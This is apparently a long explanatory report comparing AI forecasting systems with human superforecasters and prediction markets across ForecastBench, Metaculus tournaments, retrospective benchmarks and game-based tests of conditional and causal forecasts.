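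In March 2026 the institute began publishing a score that is easier to read, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Perfect forecasts score 100 on the index, and always answering "50 percent" scores 50. For market questions, the institute adds the market's average error across the whole pool of questions to the adjusted score before converting it, so a forecaster's index can change long after they made their forecasts. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their adjusted score stayed the same, because the newer questions in the pool were harder for the market. Indexes from different months are therefore not comparable.

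### From a human lead to a tie

The institute's posts, Good Judgment's account of the April standings and Dominus's August analysis give these scores:

| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Adjusted Brier score, all questions | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| January 2026 | Adjusted Brier score, all questions | 0.085 | 0.102 (Cassi and Grok) |
| March 2026 | Brier Index, all questions | 70.6 | 67.9 (Cassi and Grok) |
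| April 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 75.6 | 76.6 (Cassi) |

In October 2025 the institute estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year and would catch up with the superforecasters in November 2026. Respondents to a survey that the institute published in February 2026 expected slower progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the 2024 human scores by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

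Bridgewater had already announced a tie with the superforecasters in November 2025. On the July 2024 questions, its AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's o3 alone scored 0.1221, and the public scored 0.1451. This comparison was more direct than the leaderboard's because the AIA Forecaster answered the same questions as the superforecasters. But it answered them after many of the outcomes were known, so the developers had to keep later news out of its searches.

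A search engine told to leave out newer pages can still leak later information into a retrospective test. For example, a search for "Google stock price analysis" can return an article that reveals a later price. Alur and colleagues used another model to detect such leaks and checked 502 of its decisions by hand. They found 25 real leaks, of which the detector had missed 9, and estimated that about 1.65 percent of search results contained later information. Replacing the forecast with 50 percent on every question with at least five flagged results worsened the score by less than 1 percent. This is reassuring, although the check can't correct for leaks that the detector missed. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, doesn't accept such retrospective results as conclusive and calls for testing the systems in live tournaments.

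The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knew in advance. Cassi's was also the first named AI system to rank above them on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. Early rankings can be misleading, though. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but three had fallen behind by April as more outcomes came in.

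"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41 percent of the time if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, so they may well be somewhat worse than the superforecasters. The superforecasters' overall score is also based on limited data, with their 57 market questions counting for as much as their 521 dataset results.

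### A human baseline from 2024

The company Good Judgment disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* (July 2026), objecting that the institute compared constantly improving models with a two-year-old measurement of human performance. The superforecasters had worked largely alone, under time pressure, and had hardly updated their forecasts. In the ACE tournament, teamwork and frequent updating were associated with much better scores. An average of about eight superforecasters answered each question, while even a basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16.

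The company also argues that developers can now tailor their systems to the dataset questions, because the templates and sources are public. It adds that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. These are fair objections to the claim that AI has matched the best human forecasting, but they matter less to an agency whose realistic alternative is a few busy analysts working alone.

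Both sides have a commercial interest in the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies. AI startups such as Cassi, FutureSearch and Lightning Rod are building competing products, and some publicize their own rankings. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that the company's system is ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) promotes a small model that customers can train for their own field and run privately.

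The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 that could settle part of the argument, but it had published no results by early December. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still relied on the July post for its claim that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ForecastBench. Metaculus does run live contests between AI forecasters and current human professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead in the summer 2026 contest was too small to be significant.

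### Copying the market price

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 ranked highest among models on market questions, even though the institute had tested several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues found that it was mostly repeating the market prices in its instructions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and differed from it by a median of half a percentage point.

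The institute runs its own test models both with and without the market price. Dominus found that their median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering "50 percent", and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average these models made the forecast worse when they departed from the price.

Dominus tested whether any of 527 entrants could beat the market. Only Cassi's May 2026 system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017) were significantly better than the market by an ordinary test. But with so many tests, about two entrants would pass by luck even if none had a real advantage. After a standard correction for the number of tests, no entrant was significantly better.

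The correction is probably too strict for the superforecasters. The institute chose them as its human benchmark before anyone knew how they would do, so their result can reasonably count as a single planned test. Dominus treats Cassi the same way because the institute had singled it out in July. That is more doubtful, because the institute chose Cassi for its high rank on the same leaderboard, and that rank may partly reflect luck.

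The test was also harder than it first appears, because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price entrants received. The newer price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older one. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 34 did better than copying the newer price would have, and 69 did better than copying the older price. These counts ignore statistical significance, so some of those entries were probably lucky.

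Copying market prices also doesn't explain how Cassi matched the superforecasters' scores, because they received the same prices. One superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". If Cassi had only repeated the prices, it should have scored below the superforecasters.

### Information beyond the price

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still know something that the market doesn't. Suppose two events both happen:

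| | First event | Second event | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 60% | 90% | 0.085 |
| AI forecast | 90% | 50% | 0.130 |
| Average of the two | 75% | 70% | 0.076 |

The AI forecast is less accurate than the market price, but the average of the two is more accurate than the price alone. An AI system adds information if combining its forecasts with the price reliably improves accuracy.

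By this test, the AIA Forecaster added information beyond the market price. Alur and colleagues tried it on 322 actively traded markets in politics, economics and technology, at five dates for each market. The market price scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126. The best combination of the two gave the AI about a third of the weight and scored 0.106. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the system scored 0.085 without being given the price, and the price scored 0.096, so copying a supplied price can't explain the system's result. Both tests used past events, however, and the second was small.

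*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a more negative conclusion. The researchers, who also develop forecasting systems, first predicted outcomes from the market price alone. They then added a language model's forecast and measured how much probability the combined prediction gave to what happened. They tested 342 versions of language models this way, using about 371,000 forecasts from July 2024 to May 2026.

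Adding a model's forecast to the price raised the natural logarithm of the actual outcome's probability by about 0.001 on average. That would raise a probability of 50 percent to 50.05 percent. Newer models did no better than older ones. For superforecasters, the gain was about 0.09, which would raise 50 percent to nearly 55 percent.

The human figure comes only from the July 2024 round, so its exact size is uncertain. The AI figure mostly describes ordinary models that the institute ran with standard instructions. Systems that outside teams built to do their own research seemed to add somewhat more, but the researchers considered this evidence fragile. The study therefore gives good reason to expect little from asking a chatbot for a probability, but weaker reason to dismiss a system like Cassi's.

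*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports the strongest result for AI. Murphy's system keeps a record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open, and revises it after every search. It makes five separate attempts at each question and combines them. On 200 market questions from late 2025, it did significantly better than the market price, with a Brier Index of 85.2 compared with 81.5. Four other leading systems, including the version of Cassi from that time, were not significantly better than the price.

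Murphy also tested his system on past events. He estimated that only 1.5 percent of later information got through his filters, but even a few leaks could affect the results. When he let the system search without a date limit, its index on market questions rose by 14 points. A live test would show whether the system still improves on the market price when there is no later information to find.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) offers evidence that superforecasters can improve on market prices. It reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters were more confident than the market about Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three won. But results in different states tend to move together, so the lead may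 come from one good judgment about the national mood.

The company also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". So withholding the market price from a system may not stop it from copying that price, because it can find it through its own searches.

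An intelligence agency may care more about how accurate a system is without a market price than about whether it can beat one. If a busy market covers a question, the agency can look up the price for free. But few people trade on questions such as whether a particular general will stay loyal. On the market questions in Murphy's study, his system's index was 77.1 when it didn't receive the price, about 7 points lower than when it did and also lower than the price's own index. Without web search either, it fell to 68.7. An agency choosing a system for questions that no market covers should compare scores from tests where the systems weren't given prices.

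## Live tournaments between AI systems and human forecasters

ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time, before anyone knows the outcomes. Its professional forecasters were usually well ahead of the AI systems in 2024 and 2025, but their lead in the two 2026 contests was too small to distinguish from chance. An AI system also won Metaculus's main public tournament in 2026, although a single win is weaker evidence of skill.

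### How the contest works

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a tournament series in which developers enter AI forecasters, called bots, for $50,000 in prizes each season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the season from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. The topics ranged from geopolitics to sport, and the questions included whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15 and what the average US gasoline price would be in April.

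A new question opened to the bots every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Ten professionals, chosen for their records and clear explanations, answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each one and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots.

Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals had not answered, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot get onto the team. The two teams' forecasts give a head-to-head score for each question:

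head-to-head score = 100 × ln(b / h)

Here b is the probability the bot team gave to the correct answer, and h is the probability the professionals gave it. A negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the correct answer 60 percent, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49 percent, and a score of −1.25 means the bots gave it about 59 percent.

Because the score is logarithmic, it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the bots give an event a 1 percent chance and the professionals give it 5 percent. The bots gain about 4 points if the event doesn't happen and lose 161 if it does.

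### Scores from 2024 to 2026

These averages for the bot team come from Metaculus, and the summer 2026 result comes from Wilson. The last range is calculated from the p-value he reports.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
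| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

Bots may not have fallen further behind humans over the first four seasons. The measured gap widened while the underlying models were improving, but the intervals are so wide that the true gap could have been about 15 points in all four seasons. The questions also changed in early 2025, when Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, which bots did badly on at first. In the April–June season they scored −32.9 on multiple-choice questions and −23.2 on numeric ones, but −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, close to their 2024 results.

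The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were selected, since the two intervals are far from overlapping. No scores are available for the months in between, so it is unclear whether the bots caught up gradually or suddenly. The change from spring to summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.784).

The 2026 results also don't prove that the two sides are equal. At the spring contest's level of precision, distinguishing a 1.25-point gap from zero would take about 800 questions. The professionals had the better forecast on 64 percent of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots led by 3.5 points on numeric questions and trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions. Those samples are small, and Metaculus's software rejects some very bad numeric forecasts, which protects bots from some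 of their worst mistakes.

Individual professionals also did better against the bots than one might expect from the team scores. In spring, nine of the ten ranked above every bot, and in summer four did. These rankings add up points across questions, so they penalize bots that leave some unanswered. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score than six of the professionals in spring, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th.

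Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in July 2026 that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. The outcomes were usually known within months, so the contests do not show whether bots can match people at forecasting several years ahead. The company also cited Metaculus's statement that professionals had led every season "by a large margin". That was true of the four seasons published by then, but the spring results did not come out until September.

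### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is Metaculus's most popular tournament for people. Bots may enter but can't win prizes, according to Metaculus (2026). In June 2025 the best bot came 25th. A system from the startup Mantic then came eighth of 549 in the summer Cup, the first bot to reach the top ten, according to a magazine article reprinted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025).

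People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, and an AI came third (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). An AI won for the first time that summer, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026, reprinted from The Economist). On August 20, shortly before the summer tournament ended, bots held five of the top ten places, and one called laertes was in the lead.

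One win is weak evidence that an AI is the best forecaster, because many entrants compete on few questions. If 50 equally skilled forecasters answered nearly every question and ten of them were AI systems, an AI would win one season in five by luck alone. Alexander notes that few people who finish in the top ten do so again the next season. The record of laertes is similarly uneven. It was not in the top twenty when Metaculus ranked bots and professionals together on their 99 shared questions in spring 2026, although its developer may have improved it since.

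The Cup also rewards persistence. Points add up across questions, and Metaculus's standard score covers the whole time a question is open, so it pays to answer everything early. This is easy for software and tedious for people with jobs. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the ranks of Metaculus's own bots both among all entrants and among those who answered more than three-quarters of the questions:

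| Cup | Rank among all entrants | Rank among frequent forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026 the bot ranked in the top 3 percent of all entrants but in the bottom half of regular participants. Everyone who beat it was one of these regulars, so most of the people it outranked had skipped many questions.

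Still, a bot far worse than the best people would be unlikely to win, and five bots in the top ten are harder to attribute to luck than one. Consistent results across contests are better evidence. Cassi's and Mantic's systems were fourth and fifth in the Cup on August 20, and both had finished in the top six of the spring bot tournament. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters, and thinks AI is now close to top human performance.

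### The model or the software around it

A better forecast can come from a better language model or from better scaffolding, the software that runs the model's searches, gives it instructions and combines its answers. To compare models, Metaculus runs dozens of bots that differ mainly in the model they use. Each bot searches for news, forecasts five times using the same instructions, and combines the results.

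At first the model mattered most. A simple bot of this kind won the tournament in early 2025, and another came second of 96 that spring. As other developers adopted the leading models too, the simple bots fell behind, and the best one came 18th of 173 in spring 2026. In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots with more elaborate scaffolding beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. The leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves scores about as much as nine months of progress in models. That is roughly in line with Alexander's November 2026 estimate that general models are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

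Letting a model reason for longer also seems to help. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 4.6 to 11.3.

Combining bots helped only up to a point. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. A plain median counts the weakest bots' forecasts as much as the best bots', so an agency that buys several AI forecasters would do better to use only those with good records.

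Metaculus also surveys developers about their methods, but the results have been inconsistent. Among fall 2025 prize winners, bots that worked out base rates rigorously or limited how extreme a forecast could be tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.48. In the spring 2026 survey, both correlations were close to zero. That survey, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, tested 33 features of bots. Four had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

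Of the four, using GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, for the final forecast had the strongest correlation (0.42). Checking similar questions or prediction markets was another of the four (0.34). If that link is real, some of the bots' success may come from using human forecasts. Although extremizing had helped the Good Judgment Project and the AIA Forecaster, bots that used it tended to score worse (−0.30). That correlation could also be due to chance.

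The survey can't show cause and effect, because developers who use the newest model probably differ in other ways. Simple reliability also affects scores. One developer lost 80 points on one question because of a units error, and about 150 more by missing ten questions.

### Tests on past questions

Live contests are slow, and developers may have moved on to newer models by the time the results arrive. Tests on past questions give results within hours, but a system may have gotten the answers from its training data or a search. Instructing a model to ignore that information doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to act as if they had no information about the outcomes had Brier scores that differed by 52 percent from those of models that actually had none.

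Leaked information about outcomes can make a forecasting system look more accurate than it is. In 2024 Phan and colleagues announced a system that had slightly beaten the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.093 against 0.095. The result did not hold up on other questions. Critics thought the system's search had probably returned articles written after the forecast date. The system's lead also depended on a statistical adjustment that the researchers had not applied to the crowd's forecasts.

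The startup FutureSearch tried to prevent leaks by saving a copy of part of the web. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting test, Bench to the Future 2, which has 1,417 yes-or-no questions written in October 2025 and settled by the end of that year. For each question, the researchers saved an average of about 10,100 web pages at the time. An AI forecaster can search only these pages, so the researchers can rerun it under the same conditions and examine every search it makes.

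Using saved pages doesn't prevent a model's training data from including the outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to use later information, so the main comparisons included only models trained on data from before October 2025. More recent training data gives a model an advantage even if the data doesn't include the outcomes, because it provides better background knowledge and makes the model's searches more effective. FutureSearch makes this point about a later evaluation that included Claude Opus 5.

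The test has so many questions that it can detect much smaller differences than a tournament can. Liptay and colleagues put the smallest detectable difference at 0.004 Brier points on the 0 to 1 scale. A forecast that differs by d from the best possible probability adds d² to the expected score, so 0.004 is equivalent to being about 6 percentage points off on every question. That is a best case, because most of their reported comparisons have margins of error of 0.005 to 0.01.

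The researchers tested four leading models of early 2026 in two ways. In one, each model did its own research. In the other, all four received the same research summaries and could not search.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

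Claude had the best score when it did its own research, but Gemini scored higher when both had the same material. Claude's lead therefore seems to have come from finding better information rather than judging it better. An agency that gives a model a fixed set of classified reports might want a different model from an agency that lets the model search for information.

The same model can also give quite different answers when asked again. The researchers ran Claude eight times on 200 hard questions, and on 38 percent of them its forecasts fell on both sides of 50 percent. Averaging forecasts from two separate runs of Claude with one each from Gemini and GPT-5.4 gave a score of 0.125 on a slightly smaller set of questions, better than any of the four forecasts alone. FutureSearch's own system scored 0.119 and cost $1.68 per question. Its developers acknowledge that they may have fitted it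 too closely to this set of questions.

### Misreading political leaders

Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 questions on which Claude had done worst, either in absolute terms or compared with FutureSearch's system. They still considered most of its forecasts good, but found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. These errors were mainly about what leaders wanted and whether they would do what they said.

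One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would begin a new national strike of at least a week between October 15 and the end of 2025. The union was already on a two-week warning strike, and its president had said the next phase would be "total" with "no going back". Claude treated this as a commitment and gave a new strike a 72 percent chance. During its research, Claude had noted that the president also said the union would meet before deciding on further action, but it left this out of its final reasoning. FutureSearch's system gave 30 percent, citing progress in the talks, the union's habit of giving the government time after a warning strike, and the coming Christmas closure. The union suspended the warning strike on October 22 and signed an agreement with the government in December.

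Another question was about a Brazilian bill on recycling and reuse that the lower house had repeatedly scheduled for a vote but never voted on. Based on that history, Claude gave the bill a 30 percent chance of passing by the end of the year. Its forecast did not account for the United Nations climate summit that Brazil would host in November, which gave the government a reason to want the bill passed. FutureSearch's system did account for the summit and gave 70 percent. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. In a second run, Claude found information about the summit but raised its forecast only to 35 percent.

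The researchers used their own system's forecasts as a guard against hindsight, since the system had made them without knowing the outcomes. This helps only partly, because choosing questions on which one system did much better than the other favors cases where events happened to go the better-scoring system's way. The experts also did not review questions on which Claude had scored well, where it might have been right for bad reasons. No human forecasters took the test, so it can't show that people would have made fewer such mistakes.

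The reasoning from FutureSearch's system focused more than Claude's on how the forecast might be wrong. This was among the three most prominent features of the reasoning on 38 percent of questions for FutureSearch's system, compared with 10 percent for Claude. But the developers had given their system a set format for its explanations, which may account for part of the difference.

### Results on geopolitical questions

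These tests don't show whether AI forecasts geopolitics as well as other subjects. Metaculus breaks down its spring 2026 results by question type but not by topic. About 11 percent of the questions in Bench to the Future 2 concern international security and diplomacy, with separate groups on the Gaza war and Iran's nuclear program, but Liptay and colleagues give no scores by subject. They caution that they may have found so many errors about leaders' motives partly because many of their questions were about politics and policy.

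AI does have an advantage when the hard part is finding and reading obscure sources. De Neufville describes Preseen's system extracting Ethiopian election results from official documents in Amharic. He now thinks intuitive judgment matters less in forecasting than he once believed, because people often use it in place of research they don't have time to do. But the Nigerian case shows that a system can find the right fact and still give it too little weight.

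An intelligence agency would also want to know how well AI forecasts from private information. As of May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* had found no study that tested bots on an organization's internal questions using its own documents. Public contests reward a system for searching the web well, a skill that is of limited use when the best evidence is in a secret report.

AI systems have a clearer advantage in cost. A forecast from top human forecasters on a broad geopolitical question can take days and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to the article reprinted by Guild of Scientific Troubadours. Anthony Vassalo, who helped lead RAND's forecasting initiative, said in the article that people would need months just to make first forecasts on all the questions RAND would want to track across many regions. At $1.68 per question, FutureSearch's system could answer a thousand questions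 for less than $2,000 and answer them again whenever the news changed.

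## Forecasting the effects of a choice: the FOCUS program and AI conditional forecasts

Most questions in these contests are about what will happen, such as whether two countries will go to war by the end of the year. But a government deciding whether to impose sanctions needs to know whether they would make war more or less likely. Forecasters who are good at predicting wars may still be wrong about what sanctions would do. Their mistakes are also hard to detect, because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had chosen differently.

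### Conditional, causal and counterfactual forecasts

Questions with an "if" in them can ask for three different things:

- A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event given that another happens. If the United States imposes sanctions this year, how likely is war?
- A causal forecast gives the probability of an event if someone steps in and changes one thing. How likely would war be if the government imposed sanctions, and how likely if it didn't, with everything else the same at the start?
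- A counterfactual forecast is about a past that didn't happen. Would war have broken out last year if the government had not imposed sanctions?

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) writes a conditional forecast as P(war | sanctions) and a causal forecast as P(war | do(sanctions)). The two probabilities can be very different.

Suppose that tension between two countries is high in 30 percent of cases. Governments impose sanctions in 80 percent of the tense cases and 10 percent of the others. War follows in 20 percent of the tense cases and 1 percent of the others, whether or not there are sanctions. In 10,000 cases, the numbers would be:

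| | Cases | Wars | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, high tension | 2,400 | 480 | 20% |
| Sanctions, low tension | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| **All cases with sanctions** | 3,100 | 487 | 15.7% |
| No sanctions, high tension | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| No sanctions, low tension | 6,300 | 63 | 1% |
| **All cases without sanctions** | 6,900 | 183 | 2.7% |

War is about six times as likely after sanctions, even though sanctions have no effect on the risk. Statisticians call this confounding: tension leads to both sanctions and war, so they tend to occur together. The 15.7 percent figure is a correct conditional forecast, and it is useful to an outsider who has just heard about the sanctions, because they are a sign of high tension. But an official who took it as the effect of sanctions would be badly misled. Even if sanctions halved the risk of war, they would seem to triple it, because war would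 follow in 7.9 percent of cases with sanctions and 2.7 percent of cases without.

The remedy is to compare cases with the same level of tension and then weight each level by how common it is:

P(war | do(sanctions)) = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%

The figure without sanctions is also 6.7 percent, which correctly shows no effect.

Forecasting experts told Alexander that an AI system could do the same with many more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but manageable for software. At least one company already tries something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works. The method can fail if the system lacks a variable that affects both the decision and the outcome. If a government imposes sanctions because of a secret report that its rival is mobilizing, a system without access to the report will treat the sanctions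 as the cause of any war that follows. Including some variables also makes the answer worse. If sanctions prevent wars by weakening the rival's army, comparing only cases with equally weak armies would hide the benefit.

### FOCUS: rerunning history in a game

IARPA's FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings) program tried to improve counterfactual forecasts. Intelligence agencies make such forecasts whenever they review a failure. For example, the finding that analysts would have avoided a mistake by double-checking their assumptions is a claim about something that never happened. IARPA's *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) noted that little research had examined how often such claims are right. Agencies were therefore turning lessons from these reviews into standard practice with little evidence that the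 lessons were good.

Since nobody can rerun real history, IARPA used Civilization V, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. 80,000 Hours' 2019 interview *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything* describes the design. Software agents played the game, and forecasters read a "world report" on how it had unfolded. They then judged how a change at, say, turn 100 would have affected the game, for example whether the Incas and the Swedes would have gone to war. The organizers could score the answers because they knew how the altered games had turned out.

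IARPA barred the research teams from using machine learning, running altered games of their own, or reading the game's code. Tetlock thought this put them in much the same position as analysts reviewing policy toward Iraq, who have only the historical record. But the forecasters could see the whole map, while analysts usually have to guess what the other side is hiding.

Tetlock, Mellers and some of the superforecasters competed as the Good Judgment Project 2.0, according to Luckbox. Charles River Analytics' *The "What If" Continuum* describes another team's $4.5 million project, RAMPAGE, which aimed to have analysts work through several possible paths rather than follow a single line of reasoning to what actually happened.

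Few of the program's results are public. While it was still running, Tetlock said that some people who knew the game well made poor forecasts, and that others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. He guessed that the best forecasters would combine statistical reasoning with a good sense of strategy. IARPA now says that hundreds of people made predictions and that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but it gives no accuracy figures to support the claim of improvement. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock had also described a harder test, whether training on simulated worlds would improve people's conditional forecasts about the real one. He called the expectation that it would a "leap of faith".

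### AI systems and conditional questions

AI companies already offer conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a feature that produces the forecasts with and without a condition together, so that they are consistent. Users can partly check this consistency, because the overall chance of war must equal the average of the two conditional chances, weighted by how likely sanctions are. In the example above, 0.31 × 15.7 + 0.69 × 2.7 gives 6.7 percent. If a system gave the same two conditional forecasts but put the overall chance of war at 20 percent, its forecasts would be inconsistent. But passing this check doesn't make a forecast causal, because the misleading figures in the example pass it too.

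In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Alexander, who spoke to people at the institute. No figures are public. The systems didn't seem to fully understand conditional questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, and in November 2026 they still thought AI was worse at such questions than top superforecasters. The institute expects to have a better measurement in a few months.

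Ordinary tournaments can score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true, and they can't directly score a causal forecast. Lee and colleagues, who work with the institute, therefore turned to Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization. They save a game at turn 60, change one thing, let the software play on, and compare the result with a model's forecast. Their pilot tested two changes, switching a civilization's government to a republic and giving it 500 extra gold.

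All nine models in the main comparison forecast the altered games more accurately, on average, when told about the change. In a separate, less encouraging test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, so conditional wording alone did not make its forecasts less accurate. With the real switch to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360, much worse than the 0.250 it would have earned by always answering "50 percent". The change clearly affected the model's forecasts, but it predicted the effects poorly. Lee and colleagues present these pilots as demonstrations of the method, and two interventions are too few to show how well AI predicts effects in general.

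### Right direction, wrong size

The largest test so far comes from Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*. They used 475 Freeciv worlds and eleven kinds of change, such as altering a treasury, a city or one civilization's attitude toward another. From each saved game they ran an unchanged version, a version with the real change and a version with a placebo, meaning a trivial or irrelevant change. They scored how well a model predicted the size of an effect like this:

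size score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the actual effects)

Suppose a change gives a civilization 4 extra cities. A model that predicts 6 extra cities scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A model that predicts 12 gets the direction right but scores 1 − 8/4 = −1, lower than the 0 it would get for predicting no effect.

The table gives the main results for four leading models. Higher is better in every column. Zero means the model did no better than extending past trends (ordinary forecasts), guessing (direction) or predicting no effect (size). In the last column, zero means the model reacted as strongly to placebos as to real changes.

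| Model | Ordinary forecasts | Direction of effect | Size of effect | Real change against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

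Ten of the eleven models tested beat chance at predicting the direction of an effect, but all eleven were worse at predicting its size than a forecaster who always predicted no effect. Even when they got the direction right, 17 to 35 percent of their predictions were more than twice the actual effect. Their forecasts also shifted about as much in response to placebos as to real changes. An official who asked such a model to compare five policies might get five different forecasts even if none of the policies had any effect.

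Skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor predictor of skill at the other tasks. GLM-5.3 was the best ordinary forecaster, but it was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting the direction of effects. Li and colleagues find that their overall index correlates strongly with real-world forecasting leaderboards. But ordinary forecasts make up a third of that index, and each comparison covers only four to six models, so the correlation doesn't show that the scores for predicting effects reflect real-world skill.

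GPT-5.6 Sol improved greatly when the researchers gave it tools and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. It then beat the "no effect" forecast and mostly ignored placebos. The models' poor results seem to come largely from a lack of information about how the game's world works, though the test doesn't separate the effect of the manual from that of the tools. Nobody can write such a manual for the Middle East, because its history can't be replayed to collect such patterns.

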